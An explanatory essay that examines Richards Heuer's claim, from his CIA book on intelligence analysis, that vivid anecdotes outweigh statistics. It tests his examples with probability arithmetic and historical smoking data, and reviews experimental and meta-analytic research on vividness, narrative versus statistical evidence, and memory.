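# The vividness criterion: Heuer's claim that vivid evidence outweighs statistics

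## What did Heuer claim, and where did he get it?

The vividness criterion is Richards J. Heuer Jr.'s claim that vivid, concrete and personal information influences people more than abstract information does, even when the abstract information is better evidence. For example, a car buyer may give more weight to a brother's complaint about his car than to a magazine's figures on repair costs. Heuer spent most of his career as an operations officer at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and then wrote about the psychology of analysis. He took the idea, and most of his examples, from *Human Inference* (1980), a book by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross.

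An anecdote is a detailed account of a single case, and statistical evidence is a numerical summary of many cases. Freling (2014) makes the same distinction. Evidential value is how far a piece of information should change a belief, which may differ a good deal from how far it does. CIA analysts have used a mathematical version of evidential value. In the CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, an item of evidence is diagnostic when it is more likely to appear under one hypothesis than another. The analyst should multiply the existing odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio. An analyst who puts the odds of war at 1 to 4 should raise them to 3 to 4 after a report that is three times as likely to appear if war is coming as if it is not. A report that is equally likely either way should leave the odds at 1 to 4, however gripping it is.

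### From a defector to a chapter on evidence

Heuer studied philosophy at Williams College and joined the CIA in 1951, while a graduate student at Berkeley. The CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, a pair of memorial essays, traces his interest in bad reasoning to the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector whom some in the agency believed to be a Soviet plant. Heuer at first found the thousand-page case against Nosenko persuasive, then found the rebuttal more persuasive, and began to wonder how two opposing arguments, both full of evidence, could each convince him. He decided that both sides had argued like lawyers, picking the evidence that suited them. In 1975 he moved from operations to the analytic side of the agency, where he later headed a methods unit. He retired in 1979 but kept writing for the analysts.

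Those analysts write assessments for policymakers using embassy reports, intercepts, photographs and newspapers. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) says he chose the experiments most relevant to their work and put the technical reports into language they could understand. He warns that psychologists may complain of oversimplification. The book is based on articles from 1978 to 1986. The article on evidence, which became chapter 10, *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, appeared in 1981 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the intelligence community's journal (in the summer according to Heuer's footnote, in the winter issue according to the CIA's bibliography). Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who wrote the book's introduction, reports that Heuer's work stayed on the reading lists of courses for all new analysts.

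### The claim and its source

Heuer claims that the impact of information is "only imperfectly related to its true value as evidence". In particular, he says that people give more weight to what they see or hear for themselves than to a second-hand report that may be better evidence, and that case histories and anecdotes have more impact than more informative aggregate data.

Evidence can concern a particular case without being first-hand, and vice versa. A car buyer who overhears a stranger complaining about a Volvo has not seen the car break down, so the complaint is as second-hand as the table in the magazine. But it concerns one car, and the buyer hears the stranger's voice and grievance. A clerk who counts breakdowns as they come in observes them first-hand but produces a statistic.

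Heuer also says that some very valuable evidence will have little influence simply because it is abstract, which he considers the most serious consequence. This is a stronger claim than saying that vivid evidence outweighs statistics, because a statistic could influence people less than a story does and still influence them a good deal.

The underlying definition of vividness comes from Nisbett and Ross. *A Behavioral Strategy to Nudge Young Adults to Adopt In-Person Counseling* quotes them as defining vivid information as likely to hold attention and excite the imagination. Information is vivid to the extent that it is emotionally interesting, "concrete and imagery-provoking", and close to the person in the senses, time or space. Pallid information, such as a table, an average or an abstract argument, lacks these qualities.

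Nisbett and Ross also proposed how vividness might influence people. According to Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, they suggested that people pay closer attention to vivid information, think about it more, go over it more often, and recall it more easily. Heuer keeps the points about attention and memory, and adds that what people remember continues to affect their thinking. On memory, he cites a 1971 book by A. Paivio, which he credits with the finding that concrete words are easier to remember than abstract ones. But easier recall of words doesn't show that vivid facts are more persuasive, and Smith and Shaffer report that later experiments generally failed to find that vivid information was more persuasive.

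The definition of vividness also has a problem. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness* addresses the criticism that emotional interest and imagery are effects of a message on its audience, not features of the message. If an experimenter counts a message as vivid only when it stirs people, then "vivid messages have impact" is partly true by definition. The study instead defines vividness by how specific a message is about persons, their actions, the setting and the outcome, all of which a researcher can fix before anyone reads it.

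Heuer also took the "man-who" argument from *Human Inference*. In this argument, someone answers a statistic with one known exception, such as the man who smoked three packs a day and lived to ninety-nine. Such a man may well have existed, but his case refutes only the claim that every heavy smoker dies young, which nobody who cites the statistics on smoking is making. They are comparing rates, and one should expect a few very old men among many thousands of heavy smokers. Heuer's other example fits the pattern less closely, because no statistic is being answered when someone who has never been to Turkey passes on the opinion of a man who has. The anecdote may be the best evidence the speaker has, though it may still be weak.

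### How much one more Volvo should count

Heuer comes closest to stating how much weight an anecdote deserves when he discusses buying a Volvo. A stranger's complaint about the car may affect the buyer as much as the statistics in *Consumer Reports*, and the same complaint from a brother or close friend would probably affect the buyer more. Heuer points out that, logically, the complaint only adds one case to the sample.

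The effect of one more owner's report depends on how many owners have already reported. Suppose each owner reports either a good car or a bad one, and 90 of 900 have reported a bad one, a rate of 10.0%. One more complaint raises the rate to 91 of 901, or 10.1%. If only 10 owners had reported, 1 of them with a bad car, the same complaint would raise the rate from 10% to 2 in 11, or 18%. In general, if a share p of n owners have had a bad car, one more bad report raises the rate by (1 − p)/(n + 1). Heuer's verdict that a single owner's experience has "little evidential value" is therefore right for a car with a long record but wrong for a model that came out last month.

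The calculation also treats the stranger as an owner drawn at random, which overstates the anecdote's weight as evidence. People who are pleased with their cars seldom talk about them at length. Suppose the buyer spends a month within earshot of fifty Volvo owners, and every owner of a bad car complains aloud. If one car in ten is bad, the chance of hearing at least one complaint is 99.5%. If one in five is bad, it is almost 100%. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is about 1.005, so hearing a complaint gives the buyer almost no evidence about which is true. If the buyer had picked one owner at random and asked, a complaint would have been twice as likely with one bad car in five as with one in ten.

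Heuer's statistics cover foreign-made cars as a class. If the magazine does not break them down by make, a report about a Volvo is more relevant to the buyer's question than a report about some other import. The brother's report may also deserve a little extra weight because the buyer knows how he drives.

### Why analysts?

Heuer thought analysts were vulnerable to vivid evidence because they encounter so little of it. Most of what they know about a country comes from reading other people's accounts. Many have spent less time in the country they study, and have met fewer of its people, than academics and other officials have, partly because they work openly for the CIA. A visit is therefore memorable. It can give an analyst new insights, but it can also mislead, because most visitors get to know only a few people from a narrow part of society.

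This is an argument from circumstances, and Heuer offers no data for it. He addresses analysts' actual use of statistics in only one sentence of the chapter, writing that "it seems likely" that they too give statistical information too little weight. But in chapter 12 of the same book, *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, he suggests that analysts "may be less influenced than others" by the availability bias, the tendency to judge an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind. His reason is that analysts evaluate all the available information instead of making quick inferences. Nisbett and Ross hold that vividness works partly by making cases easy to recall, so the two remarks are in tension.

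*Individual Reasoning* (Spellman, 2011), a review for the US National Research Council, places Heuer's book among attempts to apply the psychology of systematic errors to intelligence work. Spellman notes that nearly all the research in psychology journals used American participants, typically undergraduates. She thinks the findings probably apply to analysts too, and notes that most of the errors appear in experts as well as novices. This gives some support to Heuer's guess, though the review is not a study of analysts.

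### The smoking example

Heuer's longest illustration concerns the Surgeon General's report of 1964, in which the US government's chief public-health officer linked smoking to cancer. Logically, Heuer writes, consumption per head should have fallen, and it did not do so for more than 20 years. Official figures contradict him. These are from the CDC's *Consumption Data*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took from the Department of Agriculture:

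| Year | Cigarettes per adult | Total cigarettes (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4,345 | 523.9 |
| 1964 | 4,194 | 511.3 |
| 1966 | 4,287 | 541.3 |
| 1970 | 3,985 | 536.5 |
| 1973 | 4,148 | 589.7 |
| 1980 | 3,849 | 631.5 |
| 1984 | 3,446 | 600.4 |

Cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963, the year before the report. It dropped in 1964, recovered most of the loss, dropped again at the end of the decade, rose until 1973, and then fell every year through the 1980s. By 1984 it was 21% below the peak and back at its 1946 level. Heuer would have been nearly right about the total number of cigarettes, which stayed above its 1964 level until 1991, but that was because there were more adults.

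A milder version of the point still holds, because people were slow to respond to the report. Nine years after it came out, consumption per adult was still less than 5% below the peak. But a slow response is weak evidence that people ignored the numbers because they were abstract. Nicotine is addictive, and a smoker may believe every figure in the report and still fail to quit. Over the longer run, smoking fell by a large amount. The American Cancer Society's *Tobacco Use* puts the share of American adults who smoked at 42.4% in 1965 and 10.0% in 2024.

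The dating is also inaccurate. Heuer credits the example to Nisbett and Ross, but their book appeared only 16 years after the report, so they cannot have described how people smoked twenty years after it. Heuer may have lengthened the interval when he edited and updated his articles for the 1999 book, but he cites no later source for it.

Heuer's example also compares doctors by specialty. He argues that all of them knew the statistics, yet radiologists, who examined lung X-rays every day, smoked least. Doctors who diagnosed and treated lung cancer also seldom smoked, and the further a specialty was from the lungs, the more likely its members were to keep smoking. He concludes that vivid experience influenced them more than valid data did. He gives no rates or sample sizes, and there are other plausible explanations. Smokers may have avoided lung medicine. Lung specialists presumably read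 more of the research on lungs, so they would have differed from other doctors in statistical knowledge as well as experience. Smoking could also make a chest physician's conversations with patients awkward. The specialties may also have differed in age and sex, and doctors' smoking varies with both. In *An international review of tobacco smoking in the medical profession*, a Chinese survey found that 32% of male doctors and no female doctors smoked, and an Estonian survey found that 25% of men and 11% of women did.

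Even at face value, the pattern fits vividness badly. Radiologists had the lowest rate, although a shadow on an X-ray film is less vivid than the dying patients whom doctors see at the bedside. A radiologist sees thousands of films, which amount to a large, if unsystematic, sample, and learning from them is different from trusting one story. The radiologists' experience also agreed with the statistics. The example might show that personal experience adds something to a statistic, but it cannot show that an anecdote outweighs one.

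Heuer ends his case by quoting Nisbett and Ross's claim that data summaries "have less impact than does inferior but more vivid evidence", and adds that one could endlessly cite anecdotes and controlled experiments to support it. He describes none of these experiments, although he describes others elsewhere in the chapter, including one in which mechanics estimated why cars fail to start. He relies mostly on anecdotes here, and his evidence is an imagined car buyer, two remarks about a man somebody knew, and the smokers.

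### Heuer's qualification and his advice

Heuer grants that concrete, sensory data "do and should enjoy a certain priority", and that when personal observation contradicts an abstract theory or a second-hand report, the observation should usually prevail. He finds it curious that people have popular sayings about distrusting what they read and distrusting statistics, but no comparable saying about distrusting what they see.

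Whether the observation should prevail depends on what was observed. An officer who sees that a bridge is down has better evidence than a cable reporting it intact, but an officer who finds the shopkeepers of one district content has learned about only a few shopkeepers. Heuer moves between these two situations without saying so, but the arithmetic in the Volvo example applies only to the second.

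Heuer advises analysts to give little weight to anecdotes and case histories unless they know them to be typical, and perhaps none where they can get aggregate data from a more valid sample. This is sound advice for estimating how common something is, though a sample of ten cars is weaker evidence than a sample of nine hundred. The exception for typical cases is narrow, because an analyst can know that a case is typical only by knowing about the other cases, and by then the anecdote merely illustrates what they have already established. The advice also does not cover questions that a single case can settle. If analysts have judged that a country has no missile of a certain range, one well-observed test flight at that range overturns the judgment, even if a hundred other flights were shorter.

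## Do vivid cases outweigh statistics in experiments?

In 1977 Nisbett and Eugene Borgida ran the kind of experiment that Heuer's chapter lacks. They studied undergraduates who were deciding which courses to take. Some saw average ratings from the evaluations of hundreds of earlier students, while others heard a handful of students talk about the courses. The spoken comments influenced the undergraduates' choices, but the averages did not.

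Three years later Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Nisbett tested whether people would generalise from a case even after a warning that it was unusual. According to *Biased sampling*, an online summary, participants got a story about one woman on welfare. The experimenters told some of them that she was typical of people on welfare, others that she was atypical, and a third group nothing. People drew conclusions about welfare recipients in general whether or not they had heard that she was atypical. In a companion experiment they generalised similarly from one prison guard to prison guards as a group. The warning should have made each case nearly useless as evidence about the group, since an unusual case shows only that such cases exist.

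The second of these is a real error, but the first may not be, because the undergraduates had a partial defence. Students who talk about a course can give reasons, and someone who hates group projects learns more from hearing that a course is full of them than from an average of 3.8 out of 5. The averages may have had less influence because they left out what the undergraduates wanted to know. The welfare experiment is limited as evidence for Heuer in a different way. No group read a dull version of the woman's story, so the result may show only that people generalise too readily from any single case, vivid or not.

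Heuer's claim combines two comparisons, one between vivid and dull versions of the same message and the other between a single case and a statistic. These need separate experiments because a case can be dull ("patient 14 had a fever for three days") and a statistic can be vivid ("enough people to fill this stadium die of it every year").

### Vivid wording against dull wording

Most experiments on vividness compare two versions of one message. If the facts stay the same and only the wording or pictures change, any difference in persuasion comes from the presentation. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed these experiments and judged the effect of vividness "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola (2016) quote this verdict in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* and report that Taylor and Thompson mainly blamed the loose and varied ways in which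 researchers had made messages vivid. Smith and Shaffer agree that many of the methods were questionable, such as comparing an audiovisual message with a printed one.

Taylor and Thompson also suggested why vividness seems obviously powerful outside the laboratory. In ordinary life, many things compete for a person's attention, and a vivid message is more likely to get it. Participants in an experiment have one message to read and know that the experimenter wants them to read it, so they pay attention to a dull message that they would ignore on a billboard.

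Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, tested the idea that vividness helps most when people are free to ignore a message. They presented messages on two social issues as if by accident, and people remembered the vivid versions less well than the dull ones and found them less persuasive. Frey and Eagly concluded that the colourful language and metaphors had got in the way of the argument. According to Smith and Shaffer, Frey and Eagly had expected the opposite in their second experiment and were surprised to get the same result.

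Another explanation is that people misjudge what persuades them. In two experiments from 1988, Rebecca Collins, Taylor, Thompson and Joanne Wood found that people rated a vividly worded message as more persuasive, although it did not change their attitudes more. This would explain why marketers, and perhaps Heuer, were so confident. But the experiments are weak evidence that vividness has no effect. Blondé and Girandola's analysis includes only one result from them, based on 33 students, and data from so few people are consistent with anything from a large negative effect to a moderate positive one.

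In an experiment in *The role of imagery in memory for descriptions of behavioral episodes*, a doctoral dissertation, participants formed impressions of people from descriptions of their behaviour. They recalled more of the concrete information, but the abstract information, which indicated whether the behaviour was good or bad, influenced their impressions more. Heuer's inference that information has more influence when people recall it better did not hold in this experiment.

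### What do 43 experiments add up to?

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments from 27 articles, dating from 1976 to 2015. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a vivid or a dull message, then measured their attitude to its subject, their intention to act on it, or both. About four in five of the experiments used students, and about the same share took place in the United States. Blondé and Girandola report 7,575 participants, but this total adds the 4,468 people in the attitude analysis to the 3,107 in the intention analysis and so counts many of them twice. The sample sizes they list add up to 5,188.

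They express each result as d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If people rate a proposal from 1 to 9 and the standard deviation is 2 points, a d of 0.31 means that the vivid version raised the average rating by about 0.6 of a point. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the vivid version is more favourable than 62% of the readers of the dull one, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

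| Experiments included | d for attitudes | d for intentions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Without outliers | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Without small samples | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Without negative results | 0.43 | 0.46 |

When Blondé and Girandola leave out the outliers, the averages stay above zero but fall by almost half, though they describe the findings as unchanged. At 0.17, the average reader of the vivid version is more favourable than only 57% of those who read the other version. We can learn very little from the last row of the table, because leaving out the results below zero is bound to raise the average.

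The experiments' results also vary far more than chance would explain. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences between experiments instead of sampling error, was 74% for attitudes and 79% for intentions. The results for attitudes range from −0.46 to 1.82. The highest comes from 40 students who learned chemistry with animated graphics or with words alone, which is very different from a policymaker reading a case history. Blondé and Girandola count 12 different ways of making a message vivid, so their average does not estimate the size of any one effect.

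Some results may also be missing. A funnel plot shows each experiment's effect against its precision, and if researchers publish everything, the small experiments should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Here they fell mostly on one side, which suggests that small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. Blondé and Girandola formally tested for this asymmetry, got p-values of 0.07 and 0.09, and concluded that publication bias was unlikely. That conclusion seems too optimistic. The test often misses real bias when there are few experiments, so researchers commonly use a threshold of 0.10, and both results are below it.

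The authors also excluded 30 of the 57 articles that looked eligible because they couldn't get the full text or the necessary data. They left out non-significant results reported without means and standard deviations, too. Researchers who find no effect are the most likely to write "no significant difference" and give no figures, so this rule probably removed more small effects than large ones. The real average effect is probably closer to 0.17 than to 0.31, and could be even lower.

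### Details that help and details that distract

The experiments may disagree partly because of what the vivid details bring to mind. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) tried to explain why vividness sometimes helps, sometimes hurts and often does nothing. They theorised that its effect depends on whether the information people have available is favourable. They had already reported supporting experiments in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*. In Blondé and Girandola's analysis, Kisielius and Sternthal's three comparisons of pictures with words have d values of −0.28, −0.46 and 0.16, none clearly different from zero.

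Smith and Shaffer's version of this idea concerns whether the vivid details support the argument. In their first experiment, students read a message about the dangers of smoking, drinking and overeating. The dull version said that alcohol slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely. One vivid version warned of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". Another described reactions slowed "to a snail's pace", an image just as easy to picture but unrelated to accidents. Students who read about the bloody accidents later recalled 6.5 of the message's arguments on average. Those who read about the snail recalled 4.2, the same as those who read the dull version.

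The second experiment, with 288 students, is more informative because Smith and Shaffer varied the quality of the arguments as well as the vividness. The message, adapted from Frey and Eagly's, was that airlines should not tell the public about every terrorist threat. In one vivid version the threats came from "a zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls, which supports keeping quiet about them. In the other, taken largely from Frey and Eagly, they came from "foaming martyrs". Smith and Shaffer point out that anyone who pictures a man willing to die for his cause will probably want to hear about the threat, regardless of the argument. This may be why Frey and Eagly's vivid messages failed.

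Students rated the policy from 1 to 9, and a higher number means more agreement with the message:

| Version | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, distracting | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |
| Vivid, supporting | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |

Supporting detail raised agreement with the strong arguments by about three-quarters of a point and did little for the weak ones. If anything, this kind of vividness helped people respond to the quality of the evidence. Distracting detail tended to do the opposite. The two vivid versions differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the dull version except among students who scored low on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. In that group, distracting detail eliminated the advantage of strong arguments. Students who enjoyed thinking told strong arguments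 from weak ones in every version. However, the difference between the two groups of students was not statistically significant.

The table also allows a comparison close to Heuer's own. The dull message with strong arguments beat the vivid messages with weak arguments by 1.7 and 1.9 points, much more than vividness added anywhere in the experiment. Real evidence is usually harder to rank than these arguments, one of which was that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. But the result does show that vividness need not outweigh quality, even among people who had one minute to read.

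Blondé and Girandola looked for the same pattern across their experiments and did not find it. Messages whose vivid details matched the argument had effects on attitudes that were only 0.09 larger, with a margin of error of about 0.3. This estimate is too imprecise to refute Smith and Shaffer. Whether a detail matches an argument is also a matter of judgment, and one unpublished advertising experiment that Blondé and Girandola coded as a mismatch produced some of the largest effects in the collection.

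### One case against a statistic

Only three of the 43 experiments directly compared a statistic with a narrative or anecdote. They gave very different results:

| Experiment | People | Measure | d in favour of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and Block, 1997, health | 190 | Attitude | −0.08 |
| Hong and Park, 2012, online reviews | 181 | Attitude | 0.12 |
| De Wit, Das and Vet, 2008, health risk | 118 | Intention | 2.22 |

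A d of 2.22 would mean that the average reader of the story scored higher than almost 99% of the people who read the statistics. Effects this large are very rare in persuasion research, and the standard error implies that the comparison involved only about 50 people. The result also affects another of Blondé and Girandola's findings, that testimonials change intentions more than other kinds of vivid message do. That finding rests on five experiments, including this one. Three of the others come from a single article on advertising that compared testimonials with neutral text instead of statistics.

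Better evidence comes from *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an analysis of 61 papers on whether anecdotes or statistics persuade people more. The answer depended on emotional engagement. Anecdotes had more influence when the threat was severe, the subject was health, or the decision affected the participants themselves. Statistics had more influence for mild threats, subjects other than health, and decisions that affected other people. Heuer's claim is therefore right in some situations, but the reverse is true in others. Many questions that analysts work on, such as a foreign country's grain harvest, are the kind where statistics had more influence, though a report of an imminent attack on their own city probably is not.

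The two comparisons also give different patterns. Blondé and Girandola found that vivid presentation changed attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease. Freling and colleagues found that anecdotes did best against statistics when the threat was severe. If anecdotes were powerful simply because they are vivid, we would expect both advantages to grow in the same circumstances. The two analyses cover different experiments, so the difference is only weak evidence that stories persuade through more than colourful detail.

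In an earlier working paper, *Involved but Inaccurate*, three of the same researchers (Freling, Saini and Yang) propose a reason why emotion matters. A standard theory of persuasion predicts that people with more at stake will think harder and so rely more on statistics. The researchers argue that this holds only when people do not feel vulnerable. In their view, someone who feels likely to suffer the harm becomes emotionally engaged and then gives more weight to evidence that is also emotional. In one experiment, 293 adults chose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favoured one policy and a colleague's experience favoured the other. When raising the stakes did not make people feel more vulnerable, they relied less on the colleague's experience; when it did, they relied on it more. In later experiments, the effect of vulnerability was stronger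 among people who tend to judge things in context than among those who tend to analyse the parts separately.

The insurance experiment has an advantage over a simpler design in which one group reads a story, another reads a statistic, and both support the same conclusion. If the story persuades more people to get a vaccine, a health campaign can use it, but the result doesn't show that anyone misjudged the evidence. The statistic may have persuaded people too little, or the story may have persuaded them about as much as the facts justify. When the story and the statistic conflict, as they did over the insurance policies, people's choices show which they trust more. Whether they are mistaken still depends on how many customers the ratings cover and how closely the colleague's trip resembles their own.

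In the most recent of these meta-analyses, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found that narratives made people see more risk and intend to do more about it. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on how the message presented them. These results don't fit well with the rule from the 61 papers, under which statistics should have done better on the many environmental problems that are neither health issues nor immediate personal threats. What the studies measured may explain some of the difference, since a sense of risk is partly a feeling, and a story may change it more easily than it changes an opinion about policy.

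Choi and colleagues also found that explicit statistical messages raised both perceived risk and the intention to act, and that statistics changed attitudes more when they were framed locally. A flood statistic for the reader's own town still summarises many cases, but it also has the closeness that Nisbett and Ross counted as part of vividness.

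## Why do stories stay in mind longer than statistics, and what corrects for it?

Nisbett and Ross thought vivid information influences people partly because it is easier to recall. The idea draws on the availability bias, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described in *Availability*. In one of their experiments, people heard the names of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. They recalled more of the women, and tended to think the list contained more women than men.

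Later research supports the general idea. In the standard experiment, people who list six examples of their own assertive behaviour rate themselves as more assertive than people who struggle to list twelve. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined such experiments and found a medium effect, although correcting for publication bias reduced it by up to a third. They also doubt that ease of recall alone explains the results.

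But vividness might affect memory and judgment separately. In 1986 Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis tested this in two experiments with 108 undergraduates. In one, students heard arguments about whether a woman was a fit mother to her seven-year-old son, some in concrete and colourful language. In the other, students learned whether each person on a list was at Yale or Stanford, and saw photographs of some of them. Vividness affected both memory and judgment in both experiments, but when Shedler and Manis modelled the relationship statistically, they found no sign that the effect on memory had caused the effect on judgment.

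When people form their judgments may explain this. Also in 1986, Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park distinguished judgments people form as the information arrives from those they later have to construct from memory. A student who decides during the tape that the mother is unfit can forget the evidence and keep the opinion. Shedler and Manis may also have missed a real connection, since 108 students is a small sample for this kind of analysis. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, argues that asking people to recall the original information is a poor way to find out what they had in mind when they judged.

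### What is left after a day

Asking people for the same judgment twice can show whether memory matters most when they judge later. The economists Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) did this in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* with 984 people and three imaginary products. For each product, participants guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review was positive, and a more accurate guess improved their chance of winning $30. They knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the right guess before they received any information was 50%.

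For one product, participants then saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, they learned whether a single randomly chosen review was positive and read a story of six or seven sentences about it. In one story, a man called Justin gets stale fish and a rude waiter, and leaves the restaurant determined never to return. For the third product, they got no information. They guessed immediately and again the next day, without seeing the information a second time.

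The table gives the average movement away from 50%, in percentage points:

| Information | Immediately | A day later | Justified by the numbers | Remembered its type and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 | 5.6 | 22.0 | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 | 12.3 | 18.7 | 61% |

The published article, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), puts the loss at 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

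Statistics initially influenced people slightly more than stories did. Part of that difference may come from the researchers' decision to exclude people whose beliefs moved the wrong way after a statistic, since they had no such rule for stories. Either way, stories did not have more influence than statistics at that point.

An 18-point drop is reasonable after one bad review because the participants knew nothing else about the product. Mathematically, starting with no information is like having already seen one good review and one bad one. Another bad review makes it one good review in three, so the guess should fall from 50% to 33%, about 17 points. (The researchers' figure is a little higher, presumably because the review that participants had to guess might be the one they had already seen.) By the same method, 4 good reviews out of 13 become 5 out of 15, which is also 33%. The single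 review and the thirteen therefore justify the same guess, although, as with the Volvo, the next report should change the guess less after thirteen reviews than after one.

Participants therefore gave the single review about the right weight, if we ignore the details of the story. Those details might justify a larger shift in their judgments, since other customers probably dislike stale fish too. But no participant had to weigh a story against a statistic about the same product, as Heuer's car buyer does, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have discounted the story properly.

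A day later, participants gave too little weight to the stories and far too little to the statistics. The gap therefore came from forgetting good evidence rather than from overrating the stories. This supports Heuer's worry that valuable evidence will have little influence because it is abstract, but only once people have had time to forget it.

The averages also combine people who remembered the information with people who did not. If everyone who remembered its type and direction had kept their first guess, and everyone else had gone back to 50%, the averages would have been 11.2 points for stories and 5.5 for statistics, which is close to the real figures. Graeber and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between stories and statistics among people who remembered correctly.

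### Why people lose track of statistics

Graeber and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which similar memories interfere with one another. A question about a restaurant may bring back the right memory or a similar but irrelevant one. In a simple version of the model, the chance of retrieving the right memory is 1/(1 + s), where s is the sum of every other memory's similarity to it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With two other memories at 0.2 each, the chance is 1/1.4, or 71%. With both at 0.8, it falls to 1/2.6, or 38%. Justin's dinner is easier to distinguish from other memories than a figure like "4 of 13" is, so it is more likely to be retrieved.

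If this is right, people should forget statistics more than stories as the number of products grows. Graeber and colleagues presented 1,018 people with one, three or six products. With one product, the effects of a story and a statistic faded about equally. With more products, people's memory for statistics got much worse, but their memory for stories hardly changed. An analyst who reads dozens of figures in a day is presumably more like the people with six products.

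Stories should also lose their advantage when they resemble one another. In another experiment, everyone read a positive story about a bar and negative ones about a restaurant and a café. For some people the three stories covered different subjects, and for others they all described the interior. When all three described the interior, the bar story's average effect a day later was only 1.25 points, significantly less than when the subjects differed. Some people may have remembered one of the negative stories as being about the bar, which would have moved their guesses in the wrong direction.

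Emotion seems to matter less than distinctiveness. When a story's details were neutral rather than consistent with the review, 49% of people still remembered the type and direction of the information, compared with 61% for consistent stories and 27% for statistics. Removing the emotional charge closed only about a third of the gap between stories and statistics. The published article adds that people recall a story better when its content resembles the question that prompts them. This explanation is less certain, because the 2022 version reported at most weak support for a closely related idea.

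Cues can also distort beliefs by bringing back too much of one kind of evidence. In *Associative Memory and Belief Formation*, Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann gave people news about imaginary companies and paired identical news with the same story and image. A new item reminded people of earlier items with the same story and image, so they recalled the news that agreed with the new item and overreacted to it.

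### Stories that people know to be irrelevant

Forgetting cannot explain why a story would influence someone who has just learned that it is irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, studied this with 1,500 people and four imaginary companies. Participants guessed what share of analysts rated each company positively. The right starting guess was again 50%. They then saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons, such as praise for the company's leaders. They knew there was an even chance that the analyst was describing a different company.

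After a first guess, participants learned whether the recommendation was about the right company. If it was not, they should have gone back to 50%. People who had seen only the recommendation ended up 1.3 points from 50%, in the direction it had recommended, and people who had also read or heard the story ended up 4.2 points away. A relevant recommendation would have justified moving about 17 points, so an irrelevant recommendation with a story kept about a quarter of that influence.

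Musolff and colleagues call the bare recommendation a statistic, but it is one analyst's opinion, and the story came with the same opinion. The experiment therefore measures what descriptive detail adds to a single opinion, not how an anecdote compares with a summary of many cases.

They attribute the leftover influence to mental simulation, which here means imagining the company by recalling similar ones. Praise for a brilliant management team might remind someone of well-run firms, so that an unknown company starts to seem better than average. When the person learns that the analyst meant another company, they discard the recommendation but do not notice that their starting point for judging the company has also shifted.

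In a further experiment with 1,000 people, participants said they could picture the company more vividly after an irrelevant story, rating vividness at 3.7 out of 7 instead of 3.0. They also recorded their impressions of the company, and software analysis showed that their tone of voice matched the direction of the discarded information about twice as strongly after a story. However, the researchers had asked them to talk for at least 20 seconds about a company they knew nothing about, so they had little but the story to draw on. Participants were also slightly more confident in their guesses after a story (41.6 out of 100 compared with 37.6), although those guesses were further from the truth.

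The model predicts that a neutral story should have less effect, because it does not bring mainly good or mainly bad companies to mind. Kisielius and Sternthal similarly theorised that vividness works through how favourable the available information is. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the praise and criticism with dull facts about offices and products, the story added only 0.9 points, which was not significantly different from zero. They conclude that neutral wording eliminates the effect, but the margin of error extends to 2.4 points, the same as the effect of the original written stories, so the evidence suggests but does not establish that neutral stories have less influence.

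The paper's claim that video amplifies the effect is also too strong. Irrelevant stories added 3.5 points when an animated analyst read them aloud and 2.4 points as text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's discussion nevertheless extends the claim to deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI.

### What helps?

According to the memory model, a statistic should last longer in memory if people attach some detail to it. Graeber and colleagues tested this with 666 people, who saw either a statistic or a single review without a story. Some of them also imagined a typical review and wrote it down. This made little difference to their first guesses, but a day later the information still moved their beliefs by 7.3 points, compared with 5.4 for the others. They also remembered its type and direction more often (43% compared with 33%). The others wrote nothing, so the effort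 of writing may have helped as much as the imagined details did.

In a 2023 column that RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, republished, the researchers advise communicators to pair statistics with anecdotes that agree with them and to present statistics shortly before the audience has to act. A simpler remedy is to write the figure down. The experiment tested memory, so it excluded people who admitted doing this, but an analyst can keep the table open while drafting.

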